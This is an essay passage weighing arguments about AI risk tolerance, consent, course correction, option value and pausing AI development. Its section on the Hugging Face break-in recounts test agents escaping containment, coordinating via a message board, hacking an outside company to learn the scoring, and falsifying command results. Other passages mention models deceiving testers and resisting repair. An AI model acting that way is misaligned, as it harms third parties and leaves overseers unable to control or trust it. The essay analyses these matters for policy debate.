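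| US Federal Aviation Administration | A particular kind of failure destroys a large airliner | About 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | An industrial accident kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |

The commission set the nuclear goal in 1986 at a thousandth of the risk of death from all other accidents. A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years is roughly 1 percent a year. For each person, that is a hundred times the limit for dams and about 20,000 times the nuclear goal.

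The comparison understates what people could lose by demanding safer AI. When a regulator demands a safer dam, people lose some money but can get their water or electricity elsewhere. They would lose much more by insisting on a risk no higher than 1 in 10,000 from AI that could cure most diseases. As in Bostrom's surgery analogy, patients accept operations far more dangerous than that when the alternative is worse.

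Engineers calculate the chance that an airliner will crash from tests of its parts and records of past failures, whereas the figures for AI are personal estimates. An optimist can fairly say that nobody has measured a risk of 1 percent a year, but an aircraft maker that could offer only personal estimates would not get its airliner certified. Häggström doubts that the tests AI companies run before releasing a model can supply the missing evidence. No finite number of tests can cover every situation the model will meet, and a model that can deceive its testers may pass by hiding what it can do. Running the model to test it may also be dangerous.

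Most importantly, a limit on each person's risk is the same whether people die separately or together. Some regulators therefore set a second limit, such as the British figure for 50 deaths. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants are stricter. The maximum yearly chance is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten or more people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred or more, so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times less likely. Nobody designed this rule for extinction, and extending it to 8.2 billion deaths would require odds so low that no developer could ever demonstrate them. But it is evidence that regulators consider one large disaster worse than many small accidents that kill the same number of people in total.

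### The consent argument

An agency that sets a risk limit for dams has at least some authority from the people who live downstream, but AI companies have no comparable authority to risk everyone's lives. When Coxon resigned, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

Häggström illustrates the objection with a taxi. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when a canal bridge begins to lift, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump it. You would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance that everyone in the car dies. You would refuse, but at least he asked. Häggström was writing in August 2025, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, and he pointed out that Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking. The argument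 runs:

1. It is wrong to impose a risk of death on people without their consent.
2. Building ever more powerful AI imposes a risk of death on everyone.
3. Nobody has asked them.
4. So building it is wrong, even if its expected value is positive.

The last clause makes this argument different from an expected-value calculation. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably save her. Similarly, even if Bostrom is right about everyone's life expectancy, a company would still have no right to launch.

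The first premise is too strong as stated. Häggström himself says that he risks setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street, since chance meetings helped to start the First World War, but that the probability is too small to matter. So the premise should cover only risks above some level. It also can't require everyone's agreement. If each person had a veto, Häggström argues, no large project could go ahead and technological progress would stop. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because without one individuals can't opt out.

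Häggström therefore gives up the medical idea of consent and asks for democratic consent from the whole population. That would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He thinks companies need this permission even if nobody dies, because their success would transform work and the rest of society. In his reply to Bostrom he set the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

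This version is more workable, but it doesn't fully meet the original objection. If 60 percent of passengers vote to jump the bridge, the other 40 percent haven't agreed. A vote is a fair way to decide when people disagree and nobody can opt out, which is valuable but isn't consent. There is also no world election. American voters could restrain most of the leading companies, but they are only about 4 percent of the people at risk. And voters can't be well informed if Coxon is right that executives choose reassuring words in public and admit their fear in private.

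### Two replies from optimists

The first reply is that people who die waiting for AI never consented to the delay. Aaronson made a version of this argument in 2023, when he asked what right anyone had to take generative AI away after the world had seen what it could do. A cancer patient who might have lived if AI had come sooner has as much at stake as anyone, but a government that slows AI down will do so without her permission.

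A patient may agree to a risky operation for herself, but she has no right to one that might also kill everyone else in the hospital. Still, the reply that the alternative also lacks consent has some force. If neither choice has everyone's consent, the lack of it can't by itself show which choice is right. It may be a reason to hold a vote, in which the patient counts as much as anyone else, but it isn't a reason to let a company decide.

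The other reply is that societies impose risks all the time without asking. Aaronson asked who had given earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. Societies allow cars without a referendum, although drivers kill pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. The usual defense is that the risk to each person is small and nearly everyone gains from letting people impose such risks on one another. The same defense would work for AI if its benefits reached nearly everyone and its danger were as small as that of cars, but it doesn't work for anyone who, like Musk, puts the danger at 10 percent.

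### Separate deaths and everyone at once

Suppose that AI gives every person a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, which is the limit for dams. If the deaths are independent, as they mostly are on the roads, about 820,000 people die every year. If the deaths all depend on one event, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases. But over a century, the second case carries about a 1 percent chance of extinction, while the first carries essentially none.

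The case for tolerating deaths from cars depends on those deaths happening separately. When drivers kill people, others can count the dead, compensate their families and lower the speed limit. Individuals can also reduce their own risk by staying off busy roads or moving away from a dam. Nobody could escape an AI that kills everyone, and nobody would be left to change the rules afterwards. A person who accepts that risk also accepts it for their children and for everything they hoped would outlast them. So even if people tolerate a 1 in 10,000 risk from a dam, they may not tolerate the same chance of extinction.

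The reply about people who die waiting does better on this test. Those deaths are separate, but about 0.76 percent of the world's people die each year, an annual risk 76 times the limit for dams. The reply is strongest for people who care only about their own survival. In the rerun of Bostrom's model, even modest concern for future people justified a much longer wait.

### What the public says it would accept

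Häggström thinks a "silent majority", at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. Three polls from 2025 support him. YouGov ran one in January for ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence. Gallup ran another in April and May with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with competition from China. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter that Musk signed, published the third in October.

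| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2,344 British adults | Should the law forbid the development of AI smarter than humans? | 60% in favor |
| Gallup | 3,128 American adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% for keeping the rules, 9% for speed |
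| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

(The questions are paraphrases.)

The Gallup result is the most persuasive, because the question mentioned a downside of caution and the sponsor doesn't campaign against AI. But that downside, slower development, is vague, and an optimist could object that people might answer differently if told that a delay might deprive them of a cure for cancer. A critic could reply that hearing Musk's estimate of 10 to 20 percent might also change their answers. None of these questions asked what probability of catastrophe people would accept, so the polls measure preferences about pace, not a public Faust parameter. The polls came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and opinion may have changed since.

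Britain and the United States together have about 5 percent of the world's population. If Jones is right that poorer countries may be more willing to take the risk, the worldwide majority that Häggström wants to consult might accept more danger than he would.

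## Learning from mistakes as a substitute for early restraint

Many optimists never say what chance of catastrophe they would accept, because they expect people to fix AI's faults long before any of them becomes catastrophic. They rely on course correction, which means finding and repairing a technology's faults after it is in use. Air travel became safe largely in this way, as investigators studied each crash and engineers changed the next aircraft. The argument has four premises:

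1. AI failures will be small before they are large.
2. People will notice them.
3. People will be able to repair them.
4. Repairing real failures teaches more than analysis beforehand.

If all four are true, early restraint deprives society of knowledge as well as benefits, because it prevents the small failures that would have taught people how to avoid large ones. In the decision rule, p is then low even without a restriction, and the lost knowledge adds to C.

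The first three premises all have to hold. Suppose each of three steps has a 90 percent chance of happening: a dangerous fault causes a small failure first, people notice it, and they repair the fault in time. People would then correct about 73 percent of dangerous faults (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That may be good enough if each remaining fault kills a few people, but not if one of them could kill everyone.

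### Wildavsky's case against "trial without error"

The argument is older than modern AI. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked whether adding more safety measures makes people safer. *Carrying the Fire* recounts that he opened the book by contrasting trial and error with "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything without a guarantee that it will do no harm. He objected that people often discover what is harmful only by trying it.

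Wildavsky used the term "anticipation" for trying to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, and described it as "a mode of control by a central mind". He usually preferred resilience, which means learning from errors how to recover in better shape. In a resilient society, according to Reason's review, *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, large numbers of people take small risks. Some get hurt and everyone else learns where the danger is, whereas a central authority can guard only against dangers it has thought of.

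Anticipation can also create a risk-risk tradeoff. Contemporary Thinkers gives the example of a ban on a slightly toxic chemical that leads manufacturers to use a less familiar one. A rule that makes everyone follow the safest known practice stops them from finding a safer one.

In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident began, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He thought it showed that risk is part of life. The accident suits his argument because it was survivable, and the nuclear industry later improved its training and equipment.

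But Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) describes a situation in which "the slightest error could ramify throughout the system to cause catastrophe," so people would need to anticipate any difficulty from which they could not recover. The paper is about societies that have lost confidence in their institutions and may only imagine that they are so fragile. If a danger does fit the description, however, the paper's reasoning favors anticipation, and losing control of a superintelligence would fit it. An optimist who cites Wildavsky therefore has to show that AI's failures will be recoverable.

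### AI as a normal technology

The best-known recent attempt to show this is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, whose effects take decades to spread.

Before a new ability changes society, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to adapt. This takes longest where mistakes are most serious. For example, most agencies that try to predict crime or child abuse still use simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because nobody can foresee how a more complex model will behave in every situation. Slow adoption gives people time to find faults while few depend on the technology.

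Narayanan and Kapoor also want the main defenses to be outside the model. In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, they argue that an AI system can't overcome external limits just by improving its own design. They thought controlling AI systems without aligning them was possible and not "particularly hard".

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions because these would make things "much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). This argument addresses the cost of overcaution but not what happens if AI isn't normal. In their guide, they admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. That is hard to reconcile with a policy of small corrections, because a society that finds its whole picture of AI mistaken may not have time to adjust.

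*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, also concedes that slow adoption doesn't hold back attackers, who can misuse a new model without reorganizing a company around it. The paper relies instead on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do. Its precedent is software that automatically searches for security flaws. This software has been far better than people at the task for years and anyone can download it, yet it became mainly a tool for defense. The paper admits that earlier changes of this kind were painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

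Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits on AI models give defenders only a few months before rivals catch up, and could fail all at once if someone finds a cheaper way to train a model. They would rather pay for security testing at schools, hospitals and power companies, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic biology. This is a strong argument against relying on limits alone. But defenders could use those few months, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release might give defenders time to prepare. They also call the government's record on resilience underwhelming, and the defenses they favor can't reduce the risk until someone builds them.

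An optimist about rogue AI can doubt that slow adoption will give people time to learn from mistakes. Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, told the podcaster Yascha Mounk in autumn 2026 that the arguments for a rogue superintelligence killing everyone are "not very persuasive". But he said there would be "nothing normal" about a world with superintelligence, even if it were aligned. He expects a change at least as great as the Industrial Revolution in far less time. If he is right about the speed, people will have less time to learn from each mistake, so he needs reasons other than slow adoption to think humanity is safe.

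### How each premise could fail

The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, argued that AI is unusual because it can gain abilities that even its developers didn't expect. A dangerous ability might then appear between one version of a model and the next, and the model's first serious failure could be a catastrophe. Course correction works only if people have enough time after the first visible failure to notice the fault and repair it before an unrecoverable one.

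People may also fail to notice a fault even when no deception is involved. Practolol had been on sale for years before doctors recognized the harm it did. An AI system might deceive its testers, as Häggström warned, so a clean record may be weak evidence that it is safe.

People may notice a fault and still be unable to fix it. Unlike a reactor, an AI system pursuing a goal might try to stop engineers from repairing it, because the repair would keep it from reaching that goal. A hospital that depends on a faulty system may also be unable to switch it off, and a company can't recall a model that anyone has been free to download.

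The premise that people learn more from fixing problems than from analyzing them in advance has better support. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were remarkably accurate about AI technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has acknowledged. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the election manipulation many people had predicted had not happened, while the delusions some users developed with chatbots had surprised most observers. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell takes their argument to mean that safety laws passed now would address the wrong problems.

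However, people can learn from a technology without releasing it. Before anyone had set off an atomic bomb, Bethe calculated that one wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. AI companies can let models make mistakes on isolated computers, where the mistakes should harm nobody. This gives them most of the benefit of trial and error, as long as the isolation holds.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a test environment failed to contain OpenAI's models. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

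About 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which summarizes a study by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. The most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to find out how the test was scored, so that they could cheat without losing credit. The attack couldn't have helped them, because OpenAI's scoring program didn't include the check they were trying to get around, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

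This timeline comes from that account and from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test but let the test continue |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI revokes the agents' access and blocks the weaknesses it has found |
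| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents are exchanging messages and reaching the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | An alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems leads the company to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

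OpenAI then shut down the model mainly responsible and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It isolated its tests more strictly and restricted their internet access. It now requires automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved.

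### Successful correction or a lucky escape

The incident can be read favorably as an example of course correction. OpenAI's agents took some internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face, but the damage was limited. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents within a day of the alert, published what had gone wrong and changed its methods.

Several commentators thought the incident had ordinary causes. In Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026), chief executive Dan Shipper pointed out that OpenAI had trained a model to be persistent, removed its cyber safeguards and asked it to exploit software. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, called the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and Recorded Future titled its piece *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. If they are right, ordinary repairs may be enough.

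OpenAI's own tests support the optimists. The instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses could reduce the model's tendency to break into computer systems during this kind of test by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved some of that monitoring using lessons from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would catch a different one.

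On the other reading, the correction came late and depended on luck. About eight weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the day OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The early July fix lasted less than three days. Training had also rewarded some agents for cheating, which may have made the behavior more common while nobody was correcting it.

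The alert of 19 July came from activity on OpenAI's own systems that was unrelated to Hugging Face. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. The discovery was partly luck, but Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might have traced the attack without the alert.

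The choice of target was luckier. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that a swarm could have picked a bank, a hospital or a government agency with weaker security. The harm was small because of what the agents happened to attack, and the first premise does not guarantee that the next swarm's target will keep the harm as small.

Eight weeks is still much less than the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei feared a more capable swarm could take over the internet. If the next swarm were as easy to detect, people could correct the fault in time even if his forecast were right. But these agents had already begun to falsify their records. Greenblatt reports that more than 7 percent of the transcripts studied showed false results for commands the agents had run. The cases the investigators saw were obvious trials, meant to fool the scoring program, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying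 to deceive people. A later system could use the same method to hide from its developers.

The incident also counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They expect AI's risks to appear when people deploy a system, but this system did its damage while it was still being tested. The external barriers meant to contain it also failed. They could fairly reply that OpenAI already had better controls but hadn't applied them to these tests. That supports their claim that control is technically possible, but not their confidence that it will be easy in practice, because companies have to use the controls every time.

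OpenAI learned from the failure that agents trained to work in teams may team up without permission. Researchers had already known for a decade that AI systems cheat to earn rewards, but OpenAI had not prepared for how far these agents would go. Outsiders have learned less. METR and Redwood's investigators spent six days at OpenAI under an agreement that excluded the question of whether its safeguards and planned repairs would work. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks that future investigators be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. Without such access, other companies have to rely on OpenAI's account of what went wrong. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become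 more capable.

The evidence on how the fault was noticed better fits the late-and-lucky reading. The evidence on repair better fits the favorable reading, since OpenAI could still shut the model down once it understood the problem. But the repair included restraint, as OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold into late August. An optimist can answer that this pause followed a real failure, whereas early restraint comes before one. Waiting for a failure is reasonable only if people will still be able to stop the system afterwards.

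## Which mistake can be undone

Supporters of restraint conclude that overcaution is the safer mistake because a later government can repeal a needless restriction on AI, but nobody can reverse human extinction. *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026), a plea to the people who build the most capable systems, argues that a catastrophe with survivors could also be permanent: "If we lose control, we may never recover it."

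Optimists reply that repeal doesn't bring back the patients who died while they waited for AI, and that the repeal may never come.

### What repeal can't restore

Extinction is irreversible, and the loss is almost unlimited if future people count. A halt to training new models could be reversed, though companies would have to rehire researchers, find investors and perhaps rebuild chip factories. Deaths from delayed treatments are irreversible too, but their number is limited because the delay stops causing deaths once the treatments arrive.

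A government can repeal a rule but can't undo all of its effects, and those effects grow the longer the rule lasts. If a pause lasted a century, almost everyone now alive would die during it, as they would in an extinction, although their descendants would live on. The claim that restriction is the reversible mistake therefore depends on how soon governments would reverse it.

### Option value

Option value, an idea from environmental economics, is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. Nobody can restore the wilderness after the owner builds on it, but an owner who waits can still build later, once they know how much people value the wilderness. Comparing today's best estimates of the two uses leaves out this advantage, so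 the owner should sometimes wait even if building looks slightly better on average, and even if they don't mind risk. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and a chance to learn while waiting. Amodei's objection to the pause proposed in 2023 was, in effect, that it offered no chance to learn.

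Arrow and Fisher's argument doesn't always favor restraint. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for example if people have to buy equipment that has only one use. If a rule forced AI companies to spend billions on equipment they could never use for anything else, postponing the rule would have option value.

### A case with two periods

Suppose society can launch a powerful AI system now, or wait for one period and then decide. Waiting costs 1. The system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of 100. If the danger is real, there is a one-half chance that researchers discover it during the wait and prevent the catastrophe. The expected losses are

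launch now: 0.05 × 100 = 5

wait: 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 3.5

Waiting prevents an expected loss of 2.5 and costs 1, so it is better by 1.5.

The whole 2.5 comes from learning. If researchers discovered nothing, society would launch the same system one period later at the same risk, and would have lost 1 by waiting. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates two quantities that economists often confuse: the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait, which is 2.5 here, and the net gain from waiting, which is 1.5.

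An optimist can accept all of these numbers and still want to launch now, because the wait may become permanent. Suppose the system's benefits are worth 32.5. After the wait, launching still carries an expected loss of 2.5, so never launching gives up a net value of 30. In the decision rule with a countervailing risk, M is then 30 and q is the chance that the wait never ends. Waiting is better if

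2.5 > 1 + q × 30

which means that q has to be below 5 percent. Two people who agree completely about the danger, the benefits and the research can therefore disagree about waiting, if one of them puts q at 2 percent and the other at 10.

The threshold moves with the other assumptions. In this table, each row changes one of them and keeps the rest.

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if the chance of permanence is below |
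|---|---|
| No change | 5% |
| The chance of catastrophe is 10% | 13% |
| Researchers prevent three quarters of catastrophes | 9% |
| Researchers prevent a tenth of catastrophes | Waiting is never better |
| A permanent pause gives up 90 | 1.7% |

How bad a permanent pause would be depends on whose lives count. By Bostrom's figures, a catastrophe would take 1,400 years of life from the average existing person, and a permanent pause would take 1,360. With the same 5 percent risk and the same research, the threshold for q is then about 2.6 percent, even if waiting itself does no harm. If future generations also count, extinction is far worse than a permanent pause, because people would still be born during the pause. Someone who takes this view can accept a much larger chance that the pause never ends.

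Whether a ban counts as permanent also depends on which of the two views one takes. A sixty-year ban would outlast most people alive today, so for them it is effectively permanent. On the impersonal view, sixty years hardly matter, and Bostrom notes his 2003 argument that even very long delays can be worthwhile on that view if they make extinction less likely.

Optimists who care mainly about people alive today can argue against a pause without showing that it would last forever. Suppose the period in the example is one year, each extra year adds another loss of 1, and researchers learn nothing more. A 10 percent chance that the pause runs ten years too long then adds an expected loss of 1, and waiting is still better, but the same chance that it runs twenty years too long adds 2, which makes launching now better.

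### How long past restrictions lasted

Some halts have been short. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, and they resumed most of them within a few years under safety rules. The United States paused funding for the ferret flu experiments for about three years.

Other restrictions lasted longer than the people who started them had planned. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for what the government said would be three months, and they never reopened. In 1973 the United States banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because sonic booms disturbed people on the ground. The rule limited speed instead of noise, so it also applied to quieter designs. It was still in force in 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it. Inspectors whose jobs depend on a rule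 will defend it, and so will competitors who profit from it.

A halt can also end before it becomes permanent. The nuclear powers stopped testing weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. Two years later a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, and that ban is still in force.

Restrictions seem to end sooner when many people want what they forbid. Biologists wanted to resume their experiments, whereas bans on human cloning have lasted partly because hardly anyone wants a clone. AI has far more customers than either, which suggests a pause would be short. But those customers could keep using today's models during a pause, so they might be less impatient for it to end.

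Germany's decision didn't deprive the world of nuclear power, because other countries kept building reactors. For the same reason, a national restriction on AI is unlikely to deprive humanity of AI permanently. A worldwide ban could, but only if every major government kept enforcing it. The danger of permanence therefore counts mostly against treaties like the one Yudkowsky and Soares want, and much less against a slowdown at a few American companies.

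Even a ban that governments are slow to repeal will probably end eventually. If the chance of repeal is 10 percent each year, the ban lasts ten years on average and has about a half percent chance of surviving fifty. If the chance is 2 percent each year, it lasts fifty years on average and has a 36 percent chance of surviving at least that long. The historical cases are too few and too different from AI to show which repeal rate is more realistic.

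### Whether a pause would end the momentum

A pause might last longer than anyone intended even without a law that prolonged it. On 30 November 2026, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on LessWrong, argued roughly as follows:

1. AI improves because computing gets cheaper and because investors pay for more of it.
2. Recent progress has been so fast because of the growth in investment.
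3. Investors are easily frightened, and once the momentum is gone it is hard to restart.
4. So a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long period of little funding, in which only cheaper computing would drive progress.

wolajacy concluded that this may be the best chance humanity ever gets, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

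There is good evidence that investors are easily frightened. Parkiet's *Przecena spółek AI to jeszcze nie koniec hossy* reports that share indexes for companies that build data centers or rent out AI computing fell by 25 to 30 percent between early October and 3 November 2026. Investors were reacting to the cost of financing data centers, doubts about whether AI would earn enough, and higher interest rates, not to a pause. If the money can disappear without a pause, a pause is responsible only for the extra investment it drives away. But restrictions may frighten investors too. Parkiet reports that after the midterm elections, they began to worry that Democrats would halt data center construction.

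The weakest step in the argument is from an AI winter to never developing superintelligence. The argument assumes that computing would keep getting cheaper. If its price halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost $1 billion in about eight years and $100 million in about seventeen. Progress in chips might slow without money from AI, so these dates may be too early, but the result would still be a long delay, not a permanent loss. Much of the equipment would also survive. The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet* compares it to the fiber-optic cable that companies overbuilt during the dot-com boom, which later made internet access cheap. Chips go out of date much faster than cable, though, so the comparison works better for data center buildings and their power supply.

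Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, had rejected this kind of worry on 10 November in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). She thought there was little risk of a halt lasting extremely long, because people would not forget about something so valuable. She compared the worriers to a man on fire who doesn't want anyone to put him out, in case he can never get warm again. She thought they seemed to trust the present generation far more than later ones, which could restart AI for themselves.

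The history of AI supports her. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. But remembering a technology isn't enough to revive it. Engineers never forgot that people could go to the Moon, yet nobody has walked there since 1972, largely because governments stopped paying for it. AI is easier to revive because companies can sell it. Grace's reply is therefore a strong answer to the fear that AI would be lost forever, but a weaker one to the fear of a twenty-year delay, which is long enough for many people now alive to die waiting.

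Grace also called the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation. That is right if future generations count or if the mistake is a short delay, but on Bostrom's figures for existing people, it is wrong if the mistake is a permanent ban.

### Making a pause easier to end

The people who design a pause can influence q. A simple way is to give the pause an expiry date, so that anyone who wants to extend it must win a new vote. But the date may arrive before the danger has passed. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue, the supporter of a pause suggests agreed conditions instead. "Red lines" would start the pause, and "green lines" would specify the controls that must exist before it winds down. The supporter grants that such a plan could turn into something more extreme.

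The green lines would have to be achievable. If governments demanded proof that a new system was safe, the pause might never end, because a system may deceive its testers. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's model Astra could detect around half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A company under commercial pressure may end a pause too early.

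Some researchers want a pause that is hard to reverse. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal from October 2026 under which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new models, perhaps for ten years, and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, calls this a "temporary but durable stop". Durability raises r, since nobody could cheat without the right chips. It also raises q, because somebody would have to start making training chips again after the ten years.

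A smaller step is to prepare for a pause without starting one. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a July 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. They said society might need "the option to buy time" but did not ask for a slowdown yet. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan agreed, and wanted steps that would cost little if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. Suppose the tools cost 0.2 in the two-period example, where launching now has an expected loss of 5. Ignoring the cost of any pause that follows, the tools are worthwhile if they have more than a 4 percent chance (0.2 / 5) of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.

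A warning has to come early enough for that. In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, a post from mid-2026, Grace doubted that anyone could stop AI exactly when it became necessary. She preferred to pause immediately, partly because "Building the machinery to pause makes it much easier to pause again." But the same machinery would make it easier to prolong the first pause. One commenter expected campaigners to end up demanding that it be permanent. Another pointed out that during Covid-19, governments learned how to impose restrictions but also made many people hostile to them, so an early pause might make a later one harder.

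People who welcome a restriction regardless of its justification are unlikely to campaign for its repeal when the justification disappears. When the US government banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable in June 2026, for example, Shapira thought the justification was poor but welcomed the ban in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable* because it showed that governments could act.

### Slower adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model

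Besides launching a technology or waiting, society can adopt it gradually. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023), economists at MIT, studied the best pace in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology such as generative AI makes industries more productive but may turn out to cause a disaster. People think a disaster is less likely the longer the world goes without one. If one happens, the damage is greater the more productive the technology is, and some industries that have adopted it can't switch back.

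Under these assumptions, a few industries should adopt the technology early, and the rest should follow at an increasing pace as people become more confident. Industries in which a disaster would do less harm should generally go first. The reason to wait is that some industries may be unable to stop using the technology once they start. If all of them could switch back immediately, they could use it until something went wrong and then abandon it.

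More surprisingly, when the possible damage is large, faster improvement in the technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because an industry that can't switch back suffers more as the technology becomes more powerful. This result depends on damage rising in proportion to productivity. If the damage were fixed, faster improvement would make adoption more attractive.

In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly if they don't pay for all the damage they might cause. A single tax on every industry helps but usually doesn't produce the right pace in each, because some uses are more dangerous than others.

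An optimist who follows Wildavsky could object that slow adoption also means slow learning. Gradual adoption partly answers this objection, because other industries can learn from those that start early. But slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from a system that does its damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did.

The most important assumption for the dispute about lock-in is that the planner can change the pace at any time, so regulation in the model is always reversible, even though the harm from AI can be irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore give a good reason to go slowly if governments can be relied on to speed up later, but an optimist who puts q at 10 percent doubts that they can.

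## Whether one country or company gains safety by holding back

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner sets the pace for a whole economy. Nobody sets the pace of AI for the whole world, so a company or government that slows down has to consider what its rivals will do in the meantime. Many opponents of restraint think this settles the matter, however dangerous AI may be. Their argument has four premises:

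1. If one developer holds back, its rivals will build the same systems anyway.
2. The rivals will take little longer.
3. Their systems will be no safer.
4. One developer's restraint won't change what the rivals do.

If all four are true, holding back removes almost none of the danger, so r in the decision rule is near zero and even a small C outweighs the benefit. If the rivals are more careless than the developer who holds back, r may be negative.

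### "Nobody can stop it" and "we can't stop it alone"

Some people think nobody could stop AI, even if every government tried. If so, a treaty is as useless as one company's pause. Others think only that no single country or company can stop it, in which case a treaty is the obvious remedy.

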